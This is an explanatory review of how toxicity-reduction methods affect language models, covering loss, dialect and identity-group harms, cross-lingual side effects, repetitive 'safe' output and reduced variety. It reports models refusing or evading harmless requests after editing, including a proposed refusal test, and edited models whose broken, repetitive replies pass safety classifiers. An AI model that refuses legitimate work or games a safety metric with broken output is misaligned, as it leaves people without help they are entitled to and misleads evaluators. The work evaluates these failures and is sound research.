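Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads to tell toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. More heads also reached especially high accuracy, which matters because steering uses the most accurate heads. But Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in these models, and accurate probes don't prove that it is low. A direction can separate toxic from harmless text very well and still overlap with the direction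 for slang or anatomy.

The table shows the results of attempts to reduce toxicity. Perspective scored continuations of 3,000 prompts sampled from each dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web pages. MEDA and INST are the methods that add toxicity labels to the pretraining text.

| Pretraining data | Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
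|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan text | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan text | Safety prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| No 4chan text | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan text | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan text | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| No 4chan text | Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| No 4chan text | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
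| Labelled text | MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| Labelled text | INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan text | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan text | Safety prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan text | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan text | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan text | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan text | Supervised fine-tuning | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
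| 10% 4chan text | DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without any toxicity reduction, the model trained on 10% 4chan text is clearly more toxic than the clean model. It becomes the less toxic of the two with every method that Li and colleagues tried on both.

### Comparing the models at equal toxicity

The lowest toxicity scores in the table come with large increases in loss. Strong steering lowers the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 2.63 but raises its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles perplexity, from 13.7 to 25.3. A fairer test is to compare the two models' losses at similar levels of toxicity.

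On ToxiGen, the 10% model has a large advantage. With weak steering, its toxicity is 16.25 at a loss of 2.65. The clean model needs strong steering to get down to 19.82, at a loss of 2.88. These losses correspond to perplexities of 14.2 for the 10% model and 17.8 for the clean model.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears. With medium steering, the 10% model scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering scores 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. At a milder target of about 20, the 10% model still does slightly better, with a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.72. The difference between the two datasets may arise because steering works best on text like the ToxiGen statements that Li and colleagues used to train the probes.

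The results for DPO are the best evidence that the effect isn't limited to steering. DPO reduced the clean model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts only slightly, from 31.15 to 29.67. It reduced the toxicity of the model with 10% 4chan text from 46.08 to 13.02, and the two models had almost the same loss afterwards. The model with 5% 4chan text scored 19.85 after DPO, between the other two. Above 10%, the benefit levelled off and partly reversed, with scores of 13.19 at 15% and 15.97 at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning showed a much weaker version of the same pattern.

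Li and colleagues say that weak steering of the 10% model reduces toxicity more than any baseline and has the lowest loss. On ToxiGen, that holds against MEDA, INST, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, strong steering of the clean model gives lower toxicity, and several milder methods have a lower loss.

With strong steering, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests to the clean model and 38.5% of the same number to the 10% model. This difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, and strong steering had badly damaged the 10% model's predictions anyway.

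There is less evidence about capability than about toxicity. All the MMLU scores come from models without steering, so loss is the only measure of how steering affected general capability. As earlier sections showed, a model can lose knowledge or reasoning ability with little change in its average loss. MMLU scores for the steered models, particularly the 10% model with weak steering, would be a simple and valuable addition.

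### What else could explain the 4chan result

Some of the benefit might come from informal text in general, because 4chan posts are informal as well as toxic, and Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on extra posts from a politer forum. The longer training could also have helped a little, although the models with the most 4chan text trained longest and did not have the lowest toxicity after steering or DPO.

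The entanglement explanation doesn't account for why the best share of toxic text is around 10%. If more toxic text gives toxicity a cleaner direction, 25% should work at least as well. Li and colleagues compared probe accuracy only at 0% and 25%, so their probes can't show what changes above 10%.

It is also unclear whether a model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain amount. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when models form simple linear representations of facts, such as the link between a country and its largest city. A good representation consistently appeared once the two names had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, regardless of how far training had progressed.

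If toxicity works in a similar way, large models may need very little added toxic text. Li and colleagues' 10% model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens from 4chan. A dataset of 8 trillion tokens would contain as much toxic text if only 0.025% of it were toxic, and ordinary filtering could easily leave that much behind. This is only a guess, because toxicity is a much broader concept than a single fact. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of toxic data by experiment, and they don't recommend going as high as 25%.

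Longer pretraining can also make later changes to a model more damaging. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. Toxicity reduction often involves fine-tuning, so the same procedure could harm a heavily pretrained model more, though they didn't study toxicity reduction.

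### Later work on clean pretraining data

The study by Sam and colleagues on when to introduce rewritten data is probably the closest follow-up to the 4chan experiment. It used no raw toxic text and did not measure toxicity, so it is not a replication. But its results agree with those of Li and colleagues on one point, since training only on safe text produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling.

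Sam and colleagues also trained probes on these models. The earlier a model had started on the rewritten data, the better its probes could separate safe from harmful text, especially if the data included warning tokens. But the models with the clearest separation were the safest only when the software used the warning token to choose between continuations. A clean internal representation of harm may therefore mainly help methods that use it directly, such as steering.

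Developers may also be able to reduce entanglement in a finished model. *CausalDetox* fine-tunes selected attention heads in LLaMA-3-8B to concentrate the cause of toxic output in them. Fine-tuning 18 heads lowered average toxicity on ToxiGen prompts from 0.250 to 0.220 without steering, and adding steering lowered it to 0.169 with little increase in perplexity. The paper describes this as disentangling toxicity from other concepts, but lower toxicity is weak evidence for that. Directly measuring the overlap before and after fine-tuning would be more convincing.

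### Model size and further training

Wang et al. ran the main controlled experiment on size, using five models ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same English text. They reduced toxicity through domain-adaptive training, which continues training a pretrained model on text from one domain, in this case non-toxic text, with the ordinary prediction loss.

They compared two sources of non-toxic text. The first was web text, from which they kept only the 2% of documents with the lowest Perspective scores. The second was the model's own output:

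1. Let the model write freely, with no prompt.
2. Cut its least toxic documents in half and use the first halves as prompts.
3. Have the model write 100,000 documents from these prompts.
4. Keep the less toxic half, again according to Perspective.
5. Train the model on those 50,000 documents for three epochs (passes through the data).

Each cell in the table gives toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity on held-out pretraining text, then average accuracy on nine tasks, including LAMBADA, BoolQ and HellaSwag.

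| Parameters | Before | Filtered web text | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 57% / 17.8 / 46.7 | 37% / 18.0 / 46.0 | 30% / 19.6 / 46.3 |
| 357M | 58% / 13.2 / 50.0 | 43% / 13.3 / 49.9 | 36% / 14.4 / 49.3 |
| 1.3B | 59% / 10.2 / 54.3 | 43% / 10.4 / 54.7 | 37% / 11.2 / 54.4 |
| 8.3B | 59% / 7.9 / 60.0 | 45% / 8.1 / 59.1 | 38% / 8.9 / 59.1 |
| 530B | 59% / 6.3 / 64.6 | 49% / 7.3 / 63.4 | 43% / 7.9 / 62.6 |

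The same training reduced toxicity less in larger models and raised their perplexity more. Training on its own generated text lowered the smallest model's toxicity probability by 27 points and raised its perplexity by 10%. For the largest model, toxicity probability fell by 16 points and perplexity rose by 25%. Human raters confirmed that the larger models were harder to detoxify, and their average toxicity ratings for 19 models and variants correlated at 0.97 with Perspective's scores.

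The accuracy results depend heavily on the largest model. At the tests' usual sizes, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.6 points. The four smaller models changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points, which could all be noise. Only the 530-billion-parameter model's loss of 2.0 points, after training on text it had generated, is clearly larger than that noise. Wang et al. report one result for each combination of size and data, so they can't rule out that this loss came from chance variation between training runs.

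### Getting the largest model to lower toxicity

To lower the largest model's toxicity further, Wang et al. tried training it on more text and for more epochs. They also tried adding small layers, called adapters, and training only those while leaving the original weights unchanged.

| Training of the 530B model on its own text | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 6.27 | 64.6 |
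| Standard (50,000 documents, 3 epochs) | 43% | 7.86 | 62.6 |
| 100,000 documents | 41% | 7.92 | 62.0 |
| 5 epochs | 39% | 9.63 | 58.8 |
| Adapters | 41% | 7.22 | 63.3 |

Five epochs of training reduced the largest model's toxicity to 39%, close to the 38% that the 8.3-billion-parameter model reached after standard training. But the largest model lost 5.8 points of accuracy, while the smaller one lost only 0.9.

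Much of that loss seems to come from repeating a small set of documents too often. Doubling the number of documents lowered toxicity to 41% and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points more than the standard run did. The experiment shows that a fixed training recipe suits large models less well. A recipe tuned for the largest model might have narrowed the gap.

Adapters also reduce the largest model's loss of capability. At a toxicity probability of 41%, it lost 1.3 points of accuracy with adapters, compared with 2.6 when all its weights were trained on 100,000 documents. Its perplexity was also lower with adapters, at 7.22 rather than 7.92, which is the more reliable sign of improvement. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, adapters made almost no difference. Prefix tuning, which trains a set of artificial inputs placed before the prompt, reduced toxicity less than adapters did at similar perplexity.

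The choice of method can matter more than size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy after training on its own text, but DExperts lowered its accuracy from 54.3% to 46.2%, slightly below that of the unmodified 126-million-parameter model. (Wang et al. give this drop as 9.4 points in their text, but their results show that 9.4 is the drop for DExperts combined with further training.) DExperts also cut toxicity probability to 18%, much lower than training did, so the larger reduction may explain some of the extra loss.

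The choice of training text also matters. When Wang et al. trained the same model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, toxicity probability rose from 59% to 61%. They suspect that these comments were still considerably more toxic than the model's own filtered text.

Other methods show a different relationship with size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested a prompt that asks a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt made small models noticeably worse at writing code but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it. On LAMBADA, it caused a small loss that didn't depend much on size. AURA also reduced factual recall less in the larger Falcon and MPT models than in the smaller ones. Large models may follow prompts better and have more neurons they can do without, yet still need more training to change their behavior.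 So the experiments by Wang et al. don't support a general rule that larger models lose more.

### Starting toxicity

A more toxic model has further to go, so it might seem bound to lose more. The KL divergence shows how much further. Suppose a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic with probability t, and a developer lowers this to s. Whatever the method, the divergence from the original model must be at least

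s ln(s/t) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − t))

Reducing the rate of toxic output from 10% to 5% requires a divergence of at least 0.017, and reducing it from 20% to 5% requires at least 0.094, more than five times as much. But these minimums apply only to prompts that lead to toxic text, not to chemistry questions, for example, so a precise method could leave general capability intact in both cases.

The experiments don't suggest that starting toxicity matters much by itself. All five models that Wang et al. trained started with a toxicity probability between 57% and 59%, so starting toxicity can't explain why the largest lost the most. Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B were almost equally toxic before AURA, at about 38% each, but Falcon lost six times as many points of factual recall. In the 4chan experiment, the model that started out more toxic was easier to improve, but that experiment also changed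 the pretraining data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of starting toxicity.

In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, Llama-7B had a ToxiGen rate of 23% and Falcon-7B had a rate of 14%, but the models differ in too many other ways to show whether initial toxicity affects how much capability a model loses. A better test would compare two models with the same knowledge but different levels of toxicity. Researchers could approximate this by briefly training one copy of a base model on toxic text and another on an equal amount of similar harmless text, then applying the same toxicity reduction to both.

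Starting toxicity varies with size in some model families. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual toxicity test, found that the English output of pretrained-only models became more toxic with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters, then levelled off. The models used by Wang et al. show at most a slight rise, from 57% to 59%. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* also found that instruction-tuned models were less toxic than pretrained-only ones, and that further training on human preferences made little difference.

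### Earlier instruction and safety training

Safety training may make harmful behaviour easier to remove by separating it from a model's other abilities. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by setting selected weights to zero. They first calculate a score for each weight W:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the model's loss on a set of harmful answers. If a weight's score is negative, removing it should make those answers less likely. The method removes the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also matter for ordinary instructions.

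Removing about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced the harmful answers that instruction-tuned models gave under jailbreaks. Most general test scores barely changed. Instruction following dropped the most, partly because the models refused more often. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability.

The same method worked much less well on pretrained-only models. With a loss of at most five points on TriviaQA, it reduced harmfulness by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 48% in the pretrained-only version. Orgad and colleagues also tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training, disabling its ability to refuse so that they weren't just measuring refusals. With a loss of at most ten points on TriviaQA, the method reduced harmfulness by 39% in the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and by 94% in the DPO checkpoint.

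This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the OLMo versions share the same pretraining. But each later version has had more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled study is needed. The result also may not carry over to toxicity in general, because they measured compliance with harmful requests, of which hate speech was only one type, and a model can insult people without receiving a harmful request.

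Experiments on toxicity reduction itself suggest the opposite. In the previous section's comparisons, UniDetox and the steering method STA both lowered MMLU scores more in instruction-tuned models than in pretrained-only ones. UniDetox fine-tunes models on text generated by the much weaker GPT-2 XL, which could explain its result. That can't explain the result for STA, which doesn't change any weights.

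## Losses that average benchmark scores hide

After toxicity reduction, a model can keep its scores on MMLU and the commonsense tests and still become much worse for some users, because an average dilutes any loss that affects only a few questions. If 1% of a test's questions were in African American English and accuracy on them fell from 60% to 30%, the overall score would drop by only 0.3 points, too little to detect reliably even with a paired comparison on all of MMLU. MMLU doesn't test dialects, and its answers are usually a single letter, so a model could start replying in the wrong language or repeating one word in longer responses without its score falling.

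### Dialects and identity groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, using online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless:

- Domain-adaptive training fine-tunes the model on the harmless comments.
- PPLM repeatedly adjusts the model's internal signals as it writes, guided by a toxicity classifier.
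- GeDi, a form of controlled decoding, combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller language model.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that the classifier scores as least toxic.

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets. The first was in White-aligned English, the second had the same content in African American English, and the third had 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican".

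Perplexity rose on all three sets, but least on White-aligned English. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities, so the model gave a typical token slightly less than half its former probability in the first case and less than a quarter in the second.

Unaltered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, that ratio rose to almost 400. Some of the increase in perplexity probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets. But that mismatch affected both versions of each tweet, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between dialects.

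Perplexity can't measure the effect of output filtering, because filtering leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods made the text less toxic, but all except domain-adaptive training also made it less fluent. More than 80% of raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's.

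Quality was consistently lower on prompts in African American English. Every method tended to change the subject, and raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as on the other prompts. With at most 50 prompts per dialect, a preference rate has a standard error of up to about seven percentage points, so small differences between methods could easily be chance. The drop in quality is more convincing because it appears in all the quality measures.

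Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in comments labelled toxic. If annotators label 40% of comments containing "gay" as toxic, but only 10% of comments without it, a classifier trained on those labels can treat the word alone as multiplying the odds of toxicity by six. Fine-tuning on the comments marked harmless then leaves out much of the harmless text about gay people, and using a classifier to guide decoding steers the model away from such text.

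*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes the same association between African American English and toxicity in existing detectors. Welbl and colleagues also found uneven losses in a model larger than GPT-2 after filtering its pretraining data. These losses are easy to miss because, on general prompts, toxicity reduction changed their human ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency by no more than 4%.

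One later result points the other way. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version on questions in African American English. The uncensored model's explanations scored 11% higher on a readability formula, where higher scores mean simpler writing. The researchers suggest that safety training may reduce a model's tendency to simplify its answers for speakers of the dialect. But the comparison used only questions in that dialect, so the uncensored model may just write more simply for everyone.

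*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a more direct test that developers could run before and after toxicity reduction. The researchers split matching sentences in standard and African American English into a beginning and an ending, then measure the perplexity of each ending after each beginning. A model that handles both dialects should assign lower perplexity to the ending in the same dialect as the beginning. If toxicity reduction makes the model favor standard endings after African American English beginnings, the model has become worse at continuing the dialect, even if its average perplexity has barely changed.

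### Other languages

Developers often reduce toxicity using English data and hope that the effect carries over to other languages. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between languages in 392 settings and found that the training language made a large difference. For Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, fine-tuning on Spanish reduced toxicity the most, but it also raised perplexity on neutral sentences by about 88, compared with about 12 for strong steering in the 4chan experiment. A developer who chose the training language by toxicity scores alone would have picked Spanish and probably ended up with a badly damaged model.

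The "non-toxic tasks" in that study consist of predicting neutral sentences, so the results don't show what happened to knowledge or reasoning. The paper also labels the language columns in its tables inconsistently, which makes the figures for individual language pairs hard to use.

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) tested more kinds of side effect. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on English data and gave them up to 1,000 harmless sentences to continue in each of 20 languages. They measured the continuations' fluency, variety and language consistency (the share written entirely in the prompt's language). They also tested the models on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU.

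DPO reduced toxicity in English and in the other languages for all four models. It also made both Aya models less fluent and made Llama 3.1 Instruct reply in the wrong language more often. In one example, the model continued a German prompt with toxic German text before training and with harmless text in another language afterward. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that whenever the reduction carried over to other languages, at least one measure of language ability got worse.

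Global-MMLU can't detect when a model switches languages, because the model can pick the right letter on a question in German and still answer a German user in English. Switching can also distort the toxicity score if the classifier expects German. To avoid this, the researchers scored only the continuations in the prompt's language, though including the others made little difference in this study.

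Supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 non-toxic English comments was worse than doing nothing. It raised toxicity and lowered Global-MMLU scores, language consistency and variety.

Toxicity reduction also tended to transfer less well to languages with less text on the web. The correlation was moderate, between 0.4 and 0.6 in size, and held for all models except the Aya ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend reducing toxicity in the language people will use, especially if it is rare in the pretraining data.

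Safety behaviour can also change in one language but not another. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages made some models up to four times as likely to comply with adversarial requests, while other models began to refuse too much. General capability scores didn't reflect these changes. The training wasn't meant to reduce toxicity, but toxicity reduction often involves fine-tuning too, so developers should check safety behaviour in every language they support.

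### Broken output that counts as safe

Knowledge editing changes a small set of weights so that a model responds differently to a particular input. Developers first used it to correct facts. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to harmful output and reported a limited effect on general performance. Its method, DINM, finds where to edit by comparing the model's internal signals for safe and unsafe text.

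*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that the apparent success of such edits often comes from breaking the model, which the researchers call pseudo-detoxification. In one example, the edited model answers a request for help with hacking a cash machine with "Car. Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels this reply safe, so it counts as a success.

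Researchers used DINM to edit six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 50 adversarial requests. A fairly strong edit almost eliminated unsafe responses, but it left Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B producing almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable repetition.

Their evaluation adds a simple program that flags a response as repetitive if one token dominates it, repeated sequences make up much of the text, or it ends in a loop. The researchers count both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. Suppose 2 of 50 responses are unsafe and another 45 are repetitive. The usual success rate would be 48 out of 50, or 96%. Counting repetition as failure lowers it to 3 out of 50, or 6%.

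Stronger editing generally produced fewer unsafe responses and more repetition. Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates and up to 15 editing steps, then chose the setting with the fewest failures for each model. That setting ranged from 2 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 for Mistral-7B to 13 steps at ten times that rate for Qwen2-7B.

With the setting tuned for Qwen2-7B, DINM cut the model's unsafe responses on 100 English test items from 84 to 7 according to the classifier, and from 88 to 3 according to human raters. FT-M, a more conventional editing method, left 31 according to the classifier.

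Those tests restart from the original model for each item, whereas a deployed model would need many edits at once. When the researchers made ten edits one after another, failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. The output of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit.

These experiments mostly concern harmful requests, so the rates may not apply to methods that target insults. But any toxicity classifier can make the same mistake, as the repeated fragments in Faal and colleagues' experiments showed. The repetition check takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

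The check misses other kinds of broken text, such as sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. *CausalDetox* rates fluency separately, on a scale of 0 (incoherent), 1 (mostly understandable) and 2 (natural). The rater is instructed to ignore toxicity, so that a harmless but meaningless sentence still scores 0. Developers should report the share of outputs that score 0 as well as the average.

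### Loss of variety

A model can also become less toxic by reusing a small set of safe phrases. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports the usual measure of variety, the number of distinct token sequences relative to text length, for many methods on GPT-2 Large, including those below.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Distinct two-token sequences | Distinct three-token sequences |
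|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 2.6% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Less toxic output is also less varied. However, the toxicity figures for PPO and Quark match those in the original *Quark* paper, which had a baseline of 52% rather than 25.4%. The differences in variety may therefore partly reflect different set-ups.

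The UniDetox paper by Lu and colleagues provides a cleaner comparison because it tests one method at two learning rates. On GPT-2 XL, the higher rate reduced toxicity the most but also made the generated text less varied. Perplexity and MMLU accuracy stayed close to the original model's, so those tests alone would not have revealed the loss.

DPO can also increase variety, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found in languages other than English. They counted distinct single words that weren't in the prompt, so a model that stops repeating the prompt scores higher even if its phrasing is no more varied.

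How the continuations are grouped matters even more. Suppose a model gives the same 20-token continuation 25 times, and no two-token sequence repeats within it. Each continuation scored separately has 19 distinct two-token sequences in 20 tokens, a score of 0.95. All 25 scored together still have only 19 distinct sequences, but in 500 tokens, a score of 0.04. Developers should pool all the continuations of a prompt before counting.

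Researchers measuring repetition should compare texts of similar length, since longer texts have more chances to repeat a sequence. *Detoxification for LLM* reports that models wrote shorter continuations of toxic prompts after training. Its researchers searched the output for stock replies, checked the matches by hand and found only false alarms. They concluded that the models had not collapsed into a few fixed responses.

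Comparing methods at equal toxicity also helps. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for PPO, comparing distinct sequences, perplexity and repeated four-token sequences.

### Refusal of harmless requests

In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the term "over-editing" for a model's rejection of legitimate requests after knowledge editing. These refusals contain no insults, so they improve the toxicity score. Multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood can't detect the refusals.

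Few toxicity studies measure how often models refuse harmless requests, partly because many use models that have only been pretrained, which rarely refuse anything. In the DSCD paper's comparison, SafeDecoding clearly increased refusals, but the test used only about 49 instructions, too few to reveal a small increase. Even if a model refuses none of 100 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could be as high as 3%.

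A better test would use several hundred harmless requests, including many with offensive or alarming words. For example, developers could ask the model to explain why a word is a slur, summarize a court judgment that quotes a threat, or translate an abusive message for the person who received it. They should give the same requests to the base model and count evasive answers as well as refusals, since a summary that leaves out the threat is no more useful to a lawyer than a refusal.

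### Checks to run after the main tests

| Check | Method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dialects | Measure perplexity on matching sentences in each dialect, and have people rate continuations | Perplexity rises more in one dialect, or the model changes the subject |
| Identity groups | Measure perplexity on harmless text that mentions each group | Perplexity rises more for some groups |
| Other languages | Continue neutral sentences in every supported language | More replies in the wrong language, or less fluent ones |
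| Broken output | Run a repetition detector and rate fluency separately from toxicity | Toxicity falls while repetition or nonsense increases |
| Variety | Count distinct sequences across all continuations of a prompt, at equal toxicity and similar length | The count falls, or stock phrases appear |
| Refusals | Give both models several hundred harmless requests that contain offensive or alarming words | More refusals or evasive answers than from the base model |
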